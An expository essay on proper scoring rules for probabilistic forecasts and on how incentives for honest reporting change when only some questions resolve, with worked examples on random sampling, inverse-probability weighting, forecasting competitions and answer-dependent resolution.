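# Proper scoring rules and decision markets when only some questions ever resolve

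## Scoring rules and unresolved questions

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of each possible answer to a question. For a yes/no question, it is a single number p between 0 and 1, the probability of yes. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the eventual answer into a number, which can be used to pay a person or grade a weather model. Meteorologists, economists and statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasters and to get honest probabilities from them.

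The original worry about scoring forecasts was whether forecasters would be honest. Glenn Brier worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that grading schemes led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought.

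Some notation makes the aim exact. Let y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let S(p, y) be the score for reporting p when the answer is y, with higher scores better. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is q, and who reports p, expects a score of

q S(p, 1) + (1 - q) S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if, whatever q is, no report gives a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. The strict condition is the useful one, because a flat fee of a dollar per forecast is also proper, yet it pays the same for every report and so gives the forecaster no incentive to report q.

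In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit the first clear statement of the condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp. McCarthy (1981) described that paper's set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and the first problem is to find a payment that gets the weatherman to reveal his real probabilities.

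### The quadratic rule

The standard example is the quadratic rule,

S(p, y) = -(p - y)^2.

A report of 0.9 scores -0.01 if the answer is yes and -0.81 if it is no. The squared difference without the minus sign is the Brier score, for which lower is better.

To see that the rule is strictly proper, write out the expected score for a forecaster who believes q and reports p:

-q(1 - p)^2 - (1 - q)p^2 = -q(1 - q) - (p - q)^2.

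Only the last term contains p, so the report cannot change -q(1 - q), which comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty about the question. The last term is zero when p = q and negative otherwise, so a misreport lowers the expected score by exactly (p - q)^2.

A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.7 has an expected score of -0.21 if she reports 0.7. If she reports 0.9 to sound more decisive, she scores better when the answer is yes (-0.01 instead of -0.09) but much worse when it is no (-0.81 instead of -0.49). Her expected score falls to -0.25, and the difference of 0.04 is (0.9 - 0.7)^2. Small misreports lower the expected score only slightly. Reporting 0.72 instead of 0.7 lowers it by 0.0004, so a forecaster with even a weak outside reason to shade her report may well do it.

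The same arithmetic applies to Brier's own example of ten rain forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart would do best to say 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's scale, or 0.21 after halving. Saying 0.2 every time scores 0.44, or 0.22 after halving. The difference between the halved scores is (0.2 - 0.3)^2. The ten real forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 after halving, so they showed some skill.

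Conventions still differ between papers, though the differences don't change which report is best. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards but keep Brier's double sum, so a misreport lowers the expected score by 2(p - q)^2. Waghmare and Ziegel use the single squared difference and treat it as a penalty.

### A second proper rule and an improper one

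The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which is ln p for yes and ln(1 - p) for no. It is also strictly proper. The forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of about -0.61 from reporting 0.7 and about -0.76 from reporting 0.9. The logarithmic and quadratic rules differ most for probabilities near 0 and 1. Someone who reports 1 and is wrong loses 1 point under the quadratic rule and infinitely many under the logarithmic rule, so nobody with any doubt should report certainty.

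The linear rule S(p, y) = -|p - y|, which penalizes a forecast by its distance from the answer, is improper. It looks fair, and experimental economists like it because it is easy to explain to subjects. But a forecaster who believes the probability is q expects a score of -q + (2q - 1)p. When q is above one half, this expected score rises with p, so the best report is 1. Our forecaster who believes 0.7 expects -0.42 from reporting 0.7, -0.34 from reporting 0.9, and -0.30 from reporting 1.

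In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) tested a quadratic and a linear scoring rule with real money. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 1 earned $100 if the event happened and nothing if it didn't, a report of 0.75 earned $93.75 or $43.75, and a report of 0.5 earned $75 either way. Under the linear rule, the same reports earned $100 or nothing, $75 or $25, and $50 either way. For someone who believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 1 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected payment from $79 to $70 under the quadratic rule but raises it from $58 to $70 under the linear rule.

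### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one theorem describes them all. McCarthy stated it in 1956 for questions with finitely many answers, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version. Under any scoring rule, a forecaster who believes q and reports it honestly has some expected score G(q). Leaving aside technical conditions on infinite scores, the rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (it curves upward, like a bowl) and the payments for each report p lie on the line that touches the curve at p.

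For a fixed report p, the expected score q S(p, 1) + (1 - q) S(p, 0) is a straight line in the belief q. A forecaster with belief q picks the report whose line is highest at q. Honesty is the unique best policy when, for every p, the line for p touches the convex curve G at q = p and lies below it everywhere else. For the quadratic rule, G(q) = -q(1 - q), and the gap between G and the line for p is (p - q)^2, the expected score lost by reporting p instead of q. Under the linear rule, all the lines cross at q = 1/2. The line for a report of 0 is highest below that point and the line for 1 is highest above it, so no report in between is ever the single best choice.

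The construction also runs in reverse. Starting from any smooth, strictly convex G, the payments

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 - p)G'(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) - pG'(p)

give a strictly proper rule, where G' is the slope of G.

Convexity also rewards research. Suppose the forecaster at 0.7 could make a phone call that would move her forecast to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. Her expected score under the quadratic rule is -0.21 without the call. With it, her expected score is the average of -0.09 and -0.25, or -0.17, so the call raises her expected score by 0.04. McCarthy considered this incentive from the start. His client also wanted the weatherman to carry out whatever experiments the client would have chosen, given their cost to the weatherman. McCarthy's solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary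 value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) addresses the related problem of designing a rule under which an expert's reward for a better-informed forecast matches the forecast's value to the person paying.

### What the result assumes

So far the forecaster has been risk-neutral, meaning that she cares about her average payment and not about how much it varies. Most people do care about the variation. Under the quadratic rule, a report of one half removes all the risk, and Andersen and colleagues describe it as a "magnet" for cautious subjects. If a forecaster believes 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 lower her average payment by the same amount, because each is 0.2 away from her belief, but only the report of 0.5 guarantees what she will be paid. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of money, she would report about 0.65. In an experiment with 140 subjects, Andersen and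 colleagues estimated each group's attitude to risk from separate choices among lotteries with known odds. The beliefs they inferred after correcting for risk attitudes were very different from those they would have inferred by assuming subjects were risk-neutral.

Fang and colleagues point out that the organiser can correct for risk aversion if she knows how the expert values money and that relation is invertible. She adjusts the payments so that the expert's satisfaction, rather than income, follows a proper rule. For the square-root forecaster, this means paying the square of the usual dollar amount, suitably scaled down. In practice, it is hard to know how somebody values money. But because risk aversion can in theory be corrected this way, it is separate from the problem that matters here, and the forecasters in what follows are risk-neutral.

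The result also assumes that the score is computed from the correct answer. A payment can depend only on the recorded outcome, so it elicits a belief about what will be recorded. If a clerk enters the wrong answer one time in ten, at random, a forecaster who believes the probability of yes is 0.7 should report the probability of a recorded yes, which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The distortion is small when errors are rare, but it may not be when they favor one answer, and a forecaster who knows which answer they favor will shift her report toward it.

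### When the answer never comes

Scoring a forecast also requires the question to resolve, meaning that its answer becomes known and somebody can use it to score the forecast. Many questions never resolve, or resolve too late. Some answers exist but cost too much to look up, such as whether a particular box in a county archive holds a misfiled deed. A question about sea level in 2150 will resolve, but long after anyone could pay the forecaster. Nobody will ever learn how a patient would have done on the drug that the doctor decided against.

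Scoring only the questions that resolve sometimes works, but it can mislead even when forecasters are honest. Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because some things are easier to predict than others. An honest forecaster expects a score of -0.25 on a question she thinks is a coin flip and about -0.05 on one where she is 95% sure. If the coin-flip questions go unresolved, her average score improves even though her forecasting has not.

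Adjusting a proper scoring rule can make it improper, even when the adjustment looks reasonable. Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain, to get a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

Survival analysis, a branch of medical statistics, offers a well-documented case of missing outcomes leading people to use improper scores. It studies the time until some event, often death, and studies usually end while some patients are still alive. For those patients, researchers know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. Statisticians devised several scores for such partly observed data, including a version of the Brier score from 1999. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, David Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022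 that these scores were improper, which makes them unfit for comparing forecasts or fitting models. People who knew the theory well had used them for years. A version of the logarithmic score that allows for the missing dates is proper, and a proper extension of the Brier score followed in 2023.

For honesty, the share of questions that go unscored matters less than what decides which ones do.

Chance can determine which questions resolve. For example, a fruit importer asks an inspector to estimate, for each of 200 crates, the probability that it contains spoiled fruit, then opens 20 of them at random. Whether the importer opens a crate doesn't depend on the inspector's forecast or on the state of the fruit inside.

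Sometimes whether a question resolves depends on its answer. Suppose a roofer tells each customer how likely the repaired roof is to leak over the winter. Customers whose roofs leak phone to complain, but most of the others don't phone, so the roofer hears mainly about the leaks.

The forecast itself can also determine whether a question resolves. This happens in decision markets, where traders' forecasts help to choose which action somebody takes. Suppose a woman asks a friend how likely she is to enjoy a new restaurant, and goes only if he puts the chance above one half. If he says 0.8, she has dinner there and finds out. If he says 0.2, she stays at home, and neither of them learns whether she would have liked it.

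## Why scoring a random sample keeps honesty optimal

Suppose an inspector reports a probability for each of 200 crates, and the importer opens only 20 to check his reports. If she chooses the 20 at random, he still does best to report his honest probability for every crate, including the 180 she never opens.

Take a single crate. The inspector believes it contains spoiled fruit with probability q, and he reports p. The importer opens it with probability r, the resolution probability. She pays S(p, y) if she opens the crate and nothing if she doesn't. As far as the inspector knows, there is a chance qr that she opens it and finds spoiled fruit, and a chance (1 - q)r that she opens it and finds none. His expected payment is

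q r S(p, 1) + (1 - q) r S(p, 0) = r [q S(p, 1) + (1 - q) S(p, 0)].

The bracketed term is the score he would expect if she opened every crate. Since r is positive and doesn't depend on p, multiplying by it scales every report's expected score by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. Under a strictly proper rule, q is therefore still the only best report. Under the quadratic rule, misreporting lowers the expected payment by r(p - q)^2.

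Three details of this setup don't change his best report. A fixed fee for crates that stay shut adds the same amount whatever he reports. Quadratic scores are negative, so he would prefer that she leave a crate shut, but he can't influence which ones she opens. Because she opens exactly 20, drawing one crate slightly lowers the chances of the others, but his expected total is still the sum of the expected payments for each crate, and these depend on that crate's own 10% chance of being opened, not on the other draws.

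### The conditions on r

The algebra needs three conditions, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

*The chance of resolution must not depend on the answer, given what the forecaster knows.* This condition allowed the same r to multiply both terms. Whether it holds can depend on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half the crates come from a port with poor refrigeration, where 30% spoil, and half from a better port, where 5% do. The importer opens 20% of the crates from the bad port and 5% of those from the good one, so the crates she opens contain spoiled fruit more often than the ones she doesn't (25% against 16%). An inspector who can see where each crate came from should still report 0.3 or 0.05, because she picks at random within each port. An inspector who can't see the port has a reason to misreport. He believes each crate has a 0.175 chance of being spoiled, but his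 best report is 0.25, the rate among the crates she opens.

The probability r that the importer opens a crate must be above zero. If the importer will certainly leave a crate shut, every report on it earns the same amount, so the inspector has no financial reason to report honestly. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove the corresponding result for experts who predict the effects of several possible actions, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report earns both the same expected score. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, and it can't be honest for both.

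The average resolution probability doesn't determine whether honesty is optimal on each question. Suppose the importer never opens crates on the top tier because she would need a forklift. Once the inspector notices, he can report anything for that tier, even if she opens a tenth of the warehouse overall. He still has an incentive to report honestly on the lower tiers. If he can't tell which crates she will skip, each crate has a positive chance of being opened as far as he knows, so honesty is still best until he works out the pattern. Giving every kind of crate at least a small chance of being drawn is safer.

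*The report must not change r, the chance that the crate is opened and scored.* Suppose the importer opens every crate that the inspector rates above 0.5 and a tenth of the rest. If the inspector believes the probability is 0.6, his expected score is -0.24 if he reports 0.6 and -0.025 if he reports 0.5, because the lower report will probably keep the crate shut.

Otherwise, r can take almost any value. It can be 90% for one question and 1% for another, and the forecaster can know both figures before she reports. But she must not know the result of the draw, because r would then be 1 for the questions in the sample and 0 for the rest. An organiser who chooses at random which questions to pay to resolve can therefore publish the odds, but should keep the draw secret until the reports are in.

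### What a low resolution probability weakens

Honesty stays optimal when only a random sample of questions resolves, but the forecaster loses less by misreporting. Reporting 0.9 for a belief of 0.7 worsens the expected score by 0.04 if every question resolves, and by 0.002 if 5% do.

An expected loss that small may not outweigh other motives. Suppose a forecaster gains 0.01d points from sounding confident when she overstates a probability by d. If a fraction r of questions is scored, her expected loss is rd^2, so her best d is 0.01/(2r). With every question scored, she overstates by only half a percentage point. With 5% scored, she overstates by ten points and reports a belief of 0.7 as 0.8.

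The loss of effort is probably the more serious problem, since it affects even forecasters who don't want to mislead anyone. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and could do some research that would move her to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. Her expected score is -0.25 without the research and -0.16 with it, whichever way the evidence points, so the research is worth 0.09. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.02, she should do it. When only 5% of questions resolve, the same research is worth only 0.0045, so she should skip it. She then reports 0.5, which is honest but not very useful to the client. With these numbers, the research is no longer worth the effort once r falls below about 22%.

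### Weighting by 1/r

The organiser can restore the full incentives for honesty and research by inverse-probability weighting, which multiplies the score of each resolved question by 1/r. The forecaster then gets S(p, y)/r with probability r, so her expected payment is S(p, y), as if every question resolved. When r is 5%, the weight is 20. Misreporting 0.7 as 0.9 then lowers her expected payment by 0.002 × 20 = 0.04, and the research raises it by 0.0045 × 20 = 0.09. Chen and colleagues use the same correction for decision makers who choose among actions partly at random.

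When r varies, each question needs its own weight. Chen and colleagues explain why with the example of a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each midterm. If the assistant is more likely to pick some questions than others, students will study for those and neglect the rest.

Suppose an exam has two questions, and the grader marks the first with probability 80% and the second with probability 20%. An hour of study would raise a student's mark on either question by 5 points, so it adds 4 points to her expected grade if she spends it on the first question and 1 point if she spends it on the second. Weighting the first mark by 1.25 and the second by 5 makes the hour worth 5 points either way. A student with unlimited time would prepare fully for both questions and wouldn't need the weights. Forecasters have limited time, so without weights they may report honestly on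 every question but concentrate their research on the questions most likely to resolve.

Weighting makes payments much more variable. If S is the unweighted score, the variance of the weighted payment is

E[S^2]/r - (E[S])^2.

For a forecaster who honestly reports a probability of 0.7, E[S] is -0.21 and E[S^2] is 0.0777. If r = 5% and scores are weighted by 1/r, she loses nothing 95% of the time, 1.8 points 3.5% of the time and 9.8 points 1.5% of the time.

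| | All questions resolve | 5% resolve, no weights | 5% resolve, weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting 0.9 for a belief of 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Value of the research | 0.09 | 0.0045 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation of payment, honest report of 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| Largest possible loss on one question | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The variance is about 45 times what it would be if every question resolved, so an organiser needs about 45 times as many questions to measure this forecaster's average score equally well. With weighting, the forecaster's pay is the same on average as under full scoring, so the organiser saves only by not having to open every crate.

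Forecasters may be unable to pay a large loss, but capping losses can make honesty no longer optimal. Suppose the weight is 20 and the organiser caps losses at 5 points. A forecaster who reports anything above 0.5 then loses the same 5 points when the answer is no, so one who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1. The organiser could instead add a flat 20 points to every resolved question, so that nobody ever owes money. This keeps honesty optimal and costs her one point per question on average.

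She can also reduce the variance without changing the incentives. Chen and colleagues show that only the part of the score that depends on the outcome needs the weight. For a yes/no question under the quadratic rule, she can charge every forecaster who reports p the loss an honest forecaster expects, p(1 - p), whether or not the question resolves. If it resolves, she adds 20 times the difference between the actual score and -p(1 - p). Every report has the same expected payment as before. For an honest report of 0.7, the standard deviation falls from 1.23 to 0.82 and the worst result improves from -9.8 to -5.81.

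### Cautious forecasters and lottery tickets

So far we have assumed that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. If she is risk-averse, sampling without weights doesn't make her report on a single question any worse. Her expected utility is r times what it would be under full scoring, plus a constant for the case where the question doesn't resolve, so it is still best for her to shade her report toward one half by the same amount as before.

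Weighting can make a risk-averse forecaster's reports less honest, because it increases the size of the payments. Suppose a forecaster has $1,000, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her total wealth. If a perfect forecast earns $100 and a completely wrong one earns nothing, her best report when she believes the probability is 0.7 is about 0.696. At r = 5%, weighting raises the top payment to $2,000, and her best report falls to about 0.67.

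Experimental economists often deal with risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets. The forecaster wins a fixed prize with probability 1 - (p - y)^2, where p is her report and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A report of 0.7 gives her a 91% chance if the answer is yes and a 51% chance if it is no, so if she believes 0.7, her overall chance is 79%. Reporting 0.5 would give her a 75% chance either way. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, she prefers the higher chance however cautious she is, and reports 0.7 rather than the safer 0.5.

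*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) turns this into a simple procedure. The organiser draws a random number and pays the larger of two prizes if the forecaster's error is smaller than that number. With squared error and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of the larger prize is 1 - (p - y)^2. In the paper's experiments, subjects' reports came closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic rule.

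Lottery tickets combine easily with sampling, since r multiplies the chance of winning. When r is 5%, the forecaster who believes 0.7 has a 3.95% chance of winning if she is honest and a 3.75% chance if she says one half. But the organiser can't restore the lost incentive by multiplying the chance by 20, because a 91% chance would become 1,820%. The organiser would have to offer a bigger prize instead, and to a cautious person a prize 20 times as large may be worth much less than 20 times as much.

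A forecaster who answers many questions can also hedge between them. If an organiser pays for every answer, and most of a cautious forecaster's earnings depend on the incumbent winning an election, she may shade another report toward the challenger as insurance. Experimenters meet the same problem when a subject makes several decisions in one session. Many pay for only one decision, which they pick at random at the end, so the subject can't use one decision to insure another.

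*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) sets out the assumptions behind paying subjects for one randomly chosen decision. Before the draw, a subject holds a list of possible rewards, one for each decision that might be drawn. The key assumption is monotonicity: if she replaces any reward on the list with one she prefers and leaves the rest alone, she prefers the new list. She then does best by making her favorite choice in each decision. Assuming only monotonicity, the paper proves that paying for one randomly chosen decision is essentially the only payment scheme that gives subjects a reason to choose truthfully throughout.

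That result covers only interactions between decisions. Under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse forecaster may still misreport on the one question that is scored, which the lottery tickets are meant to prevent. Paying for one question in 200 also makes r 0.5%, so research worth 0.09 when payment is certain is worth 0.00045 unless the organiser raises the stakes.

### Prizes for the top rank

Most forecasting competitions rank contestants by score and give prizes to those at the top. A contestant then wants to maximize her chance of finishing ahead, which isn't the same as maximizing her expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters, who believe its probability is 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only when the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself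 a 20% chance of winning. She can raise that to 80% by reporting anything above 0.9, because she then wins whenever the event happens.

The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning with an honest report. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. To get an even chance of winning, Alice has to report more than 0.9 or less than 0.1.

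Some contestants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

The distortion grows when few questions resolve, because luck then affects the ranking more. The advantage from skill grows in proportion to the number of resolved questions, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. If only 5% of those 400 questions resolve, only 20 count, and by the same arithmetic the worse forecaster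 wins about a third of the time. The problem is worse with many contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated large tournaments of about 100 questions and found that the winner was often not among the most accurate forecasters.

If luck largely decides the ranking, a contestant can gain by making her score more variable, even if that lowers its average. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others for a top-three place, using the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus and questions with numerical answers. In a five-question tournament, she placed 13.46% of the time if she was honest, 16.2% if she optimally distorted one forecast, and 17.3% if she distorted two. After roughly ten questions, the gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller.

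Adding more questions doesn't entirely remove the problem. For any number of events, Witkowski and colleagues construct a case in which the contestants agree on all but the last event and one of them should report a probability of 1 when she believes it is 0.8. They also prove that no competition can make honesty the unique best policy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A contestant can make infinitely many reports, but there are only finitely many sets of outcomes in which she could win, so at least two different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

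Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery. With n contestants and scores between 0 and 1, each wins a single-event contest with probability

1/n + (1/n)(her score - the average score of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1. A contestant can't change the others' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. Dividing each score by the total would also make the probabilities add up to 1, but would multiply her score by a factor that depends on the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a contestant who believes the probability is 0.5 faces a rival who always reports 1. If the organiser divides by the total, she has a 71% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 74% chance if she reports 0.8.

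For a contest with many events, the organiser can draw one event at random and run the lottery on that event alone. Honesty is then optimal on every event, even though only one has to resolve, provided that each had a chance of being drawn. However, the best forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n in a field of n forecasters, or 2% in a field of 100, so one resolved event is far from enough to identify them.

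Witkowski and colleagues improve on this by running a separate lottery for every event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 1. Honesty stays optimal if contestants believe that one event carries no information about the others. But the method needs many events, and the number needed grows slightly faster than the number of contestants.

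Frongillo and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer resolved questions when there are many contestants, if the organiser will accept reports that are only nearly honest. It still selects the winner at random, but the odds rise exponentially with total score, at a rate low enough that no contestant has reason to report far from her beliefs. Suppose there are 100 contestants and the organiser wants a 95% chance of picking someone whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best. By their formula, about 166,000 resolved questions are enough to guarantee this while keeping sensible reports within one percentage point of contestants' beliefs. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer questions would probably do. For comparison, the basketball contest that Landgraf won had 442 contestants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no questions.

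## What happens when resolution depends on the answer

Suppose the roofer who forecasts leaks has 1,000 customers. In the spring, a trade association asks all of them whether their roofs leaked over the winter. Customers whose roofs leaked answer 60% of the time, and the others 20%. The association pays the roofer under a strictly proper rule for each forecast it can check. If he believes a roof has a 30% chance of leaking, his best report is about 56%.

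To see why, let r1 be the chance that a question resolves if the answer is yes, and r0 the chance if it is no. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects

q r1 S(p, 1) + (1 - q) r0 S(p, 0).

When r1 and r0 are equal, they come out as a common factor and honesty stays optimal. When they differ, we can still divide by the overall chance of resolution, m = q r1 + (1 - q) r0, which turns the two coefficients into probabilities that add up to 1. The expected payment becomes

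m [q* S(p, 1) + (1 - q*) S(p, 0)], where q* = q r1 / (q r1 + (1 - q) r0).

The bracket is the expected score of someone who believes q*, the probability of yes given that the question resolves, so under any strictly proper rule q* is the only best report. For the roofer, q r1 is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and (1 - q) r0 is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so q* is 0.18/0.32 = 0.5625. Under the quadratic rule, his expected score is -0.079 if he reports 0.5625 and -0.101 if he reports 0.3.

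The formula is simpler in odds form, where it multiplies the odds of yes by r1/r0. Here, odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7. Only the ratio of the response rates matters, so rates of 6% and 2% would distort his report just as much, while rates of 60% and 55% would move it only from 0.3 to 0.32.

He can't see the problem in his record. Suppose all 1,000 roofs have a 30% chance of leaking. About 300 leak, and 180 of those customers reply. Of the 700 with dry roofs, 140 reply. Leaks make up 56.25% of the replies, so a roofer who said 0.5625 every time looks perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as his forecasts imply. One who said 0.3 seems to have badly underestimated the leaks. Even an honest roofer could drift toward 0.5625 by learning from his record.

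In a sense 0.5625 is a correct forecast, but it is the probability that a customer's roof will have leaked if she replies. A customer deciding whether to store a piano in the attic needs the 30% rate among all customers. Among the 680 who never reply, only 120 roofs leaked, or about 18%. Sending more letters at the same response rates would only give a more precise estimate of the leak rate among customers who reply.

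The same distortion appears when there are many possible answers. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes Gneiting and Ranjan's 2011 proof that if a grader multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is proportional to the weight times the true probability. The dilemma of the title is that the public mostly examines forecasts after disasters. In the paper's simulation, an "extremist" added 2.5 to every forecast made by an ideal forecaster. The extremist's average error was about four times as large as the ideal forecaster's over all outcomes (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35).

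Whether anyone examines a real forecast can also depend on the outcome. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Forecasters who reassure the public are not put on trial when no earthquake follows.

### Deadlines and early answers

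Suppose an organiser asks in 2025, "Will the old bridge close by 2030?", and at the start of 2027 she scores whichever of her questions have resolved. If the bridge has closed, the question has resolved yes. But it can't resolve no until the deadline passes, so r0 is zero and q* is 1. Even a forecaster who thinks the chance of a yes is 2% should report 1, as long as the bridge might close before 2027. A lower report would reduce the forecaster's score if the bridge closed by then and make no difference otherwise.

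Some questions can only resolve early as no. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who could score the question in 2025 must have had the answer no. When they checked datasets that researchers had used to test language models, they found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way. (Such questions can enter training sets too.)

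A few questions that resolve early can shift a forecasting record. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, collected forecasts on 2,018 yes/no questions that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still ahead, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yes, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. In Lehmann's simulation, even a forecaster who knew every probability exactly seemed to give probabilities that were too low until all the deadlines had passed.

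A forecasting site normally scores the remaining questions later. If forecasters don't mind when they get their points, this removes the incentive to exaggerate, because every question eventually counts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that impatience restores that incentive. In its example, Alice leads Bob by one game in a best-of-three series. She can win the series in the next game, but Bob can't win it until the third. If they are evenly matched, Alice's chance of winning the series is 0.75, including a 0.5 chance of winning it in the next game. A forecaster who values points 10% more if they come one game sooner does best to report 0.762. The forecaster's impatience has the same effect as a higher probability that the question resolves if the answer is yes.

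Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect among 202 active Metaculus forecasters. They compared questions with a fixed date, such as who would control the Senate after an election, with questions where the event could happen at any time before a deadline. In their fitted model, events that happened 30% of the time received an average forecast of 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could come early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%. The difference remained when they compared forecasts made by the same person and adjusted for topic.

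Impatience probably doesn't explain all of it. To move a report from 70% to 79%, a forecaster would have to value points for a yes about 60% more than points for a no, yet half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead. People may also overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a cognitive bias is responsible, because forecasts were too low in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But someone who expects too much change would also forecast too low on those questions.

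### Repairs

The simplest fix is to wait for the deadline and then score every question, including those that resolved early. Forecasters must also wait until the deadline to get their points for an early yes, or impatience will still matter. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best option in most areas. This approach requires someone to be able to establish every possible answer by the scoring date. Anyone checking a track record should leave out all questions whose deadlines haven't passed, even those that have already resolved.

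Counting open questions as no gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. For example, a forecaster might give a bridge a 30% chance of closing by 2030 and a 12% chance of closing before 2027. If the organiser will record a no in 2027 because the bridge hasn't closed yet, the forecaster maximises their expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting 12% instead of 30%.

Waiting for a fair check can take decades. In 2008, the U.S. Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 near Ridgecrest at less than 10%. Earthquakes of magnitude up to 7.1 struck there in 2019, but Lehmann points out that a fair check of the forecasts as published has to wait until 2038. If the Survey had given a probability for each year, anyone could check the years already past.

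An organiser who knows r1 and r0 can instead multiply the score by 1/r1 when the answer is yes and by 1/r0 when it is no. The expected payment is then

q r1 S(p, 1)/r1 + (1 - q) r0 S(p, 0)/r0 = q S(p, 1) + (1 - q) S(p, 0),

and honesty is optimal again. For the roofer, the weights are about 1.67 for a leak and 5 for a dry roof. Both probabilities must be above zero, because no weight can help if one of the answers never comes in. They must also be right. If the association thinks that 30% of customers with dry roofs reply, when really 20% do, the roofer's best report is 0.39.

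The association can't work out the response rates r1 and r0 from the replies alone. It could also visit a random tenth of the 680 silent customers and expect to find about 12 leaks and 56 dry roofs. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 120 leaks and 560 dry roofs among the silent customers, which is enough, with the replies, to estimate both rates.

After the visits, though, the association doesn't need to know the response rates. It can give each reply a weight of 1 and each visit a weight of 10. A leaky roof then has an average weight of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 1, and a dry one has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 1. The roofer should report 0.3 whatever the response rates are, as long as he doesn't know whom the association will visit.

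A third option is to choose the sample before anyone knows the answers. In the autumn, the association draws 50 addresses by lot and keeps them secret. In the spring, it visits all 50 and ignores letters from everybody else. This gives every roof the same 5% chance of counting, but only if the association gets an answer at every address. If some owners aren't home, it has to keep going back. Replacing them with neighbors who are eager to talk would bring back the original problem.

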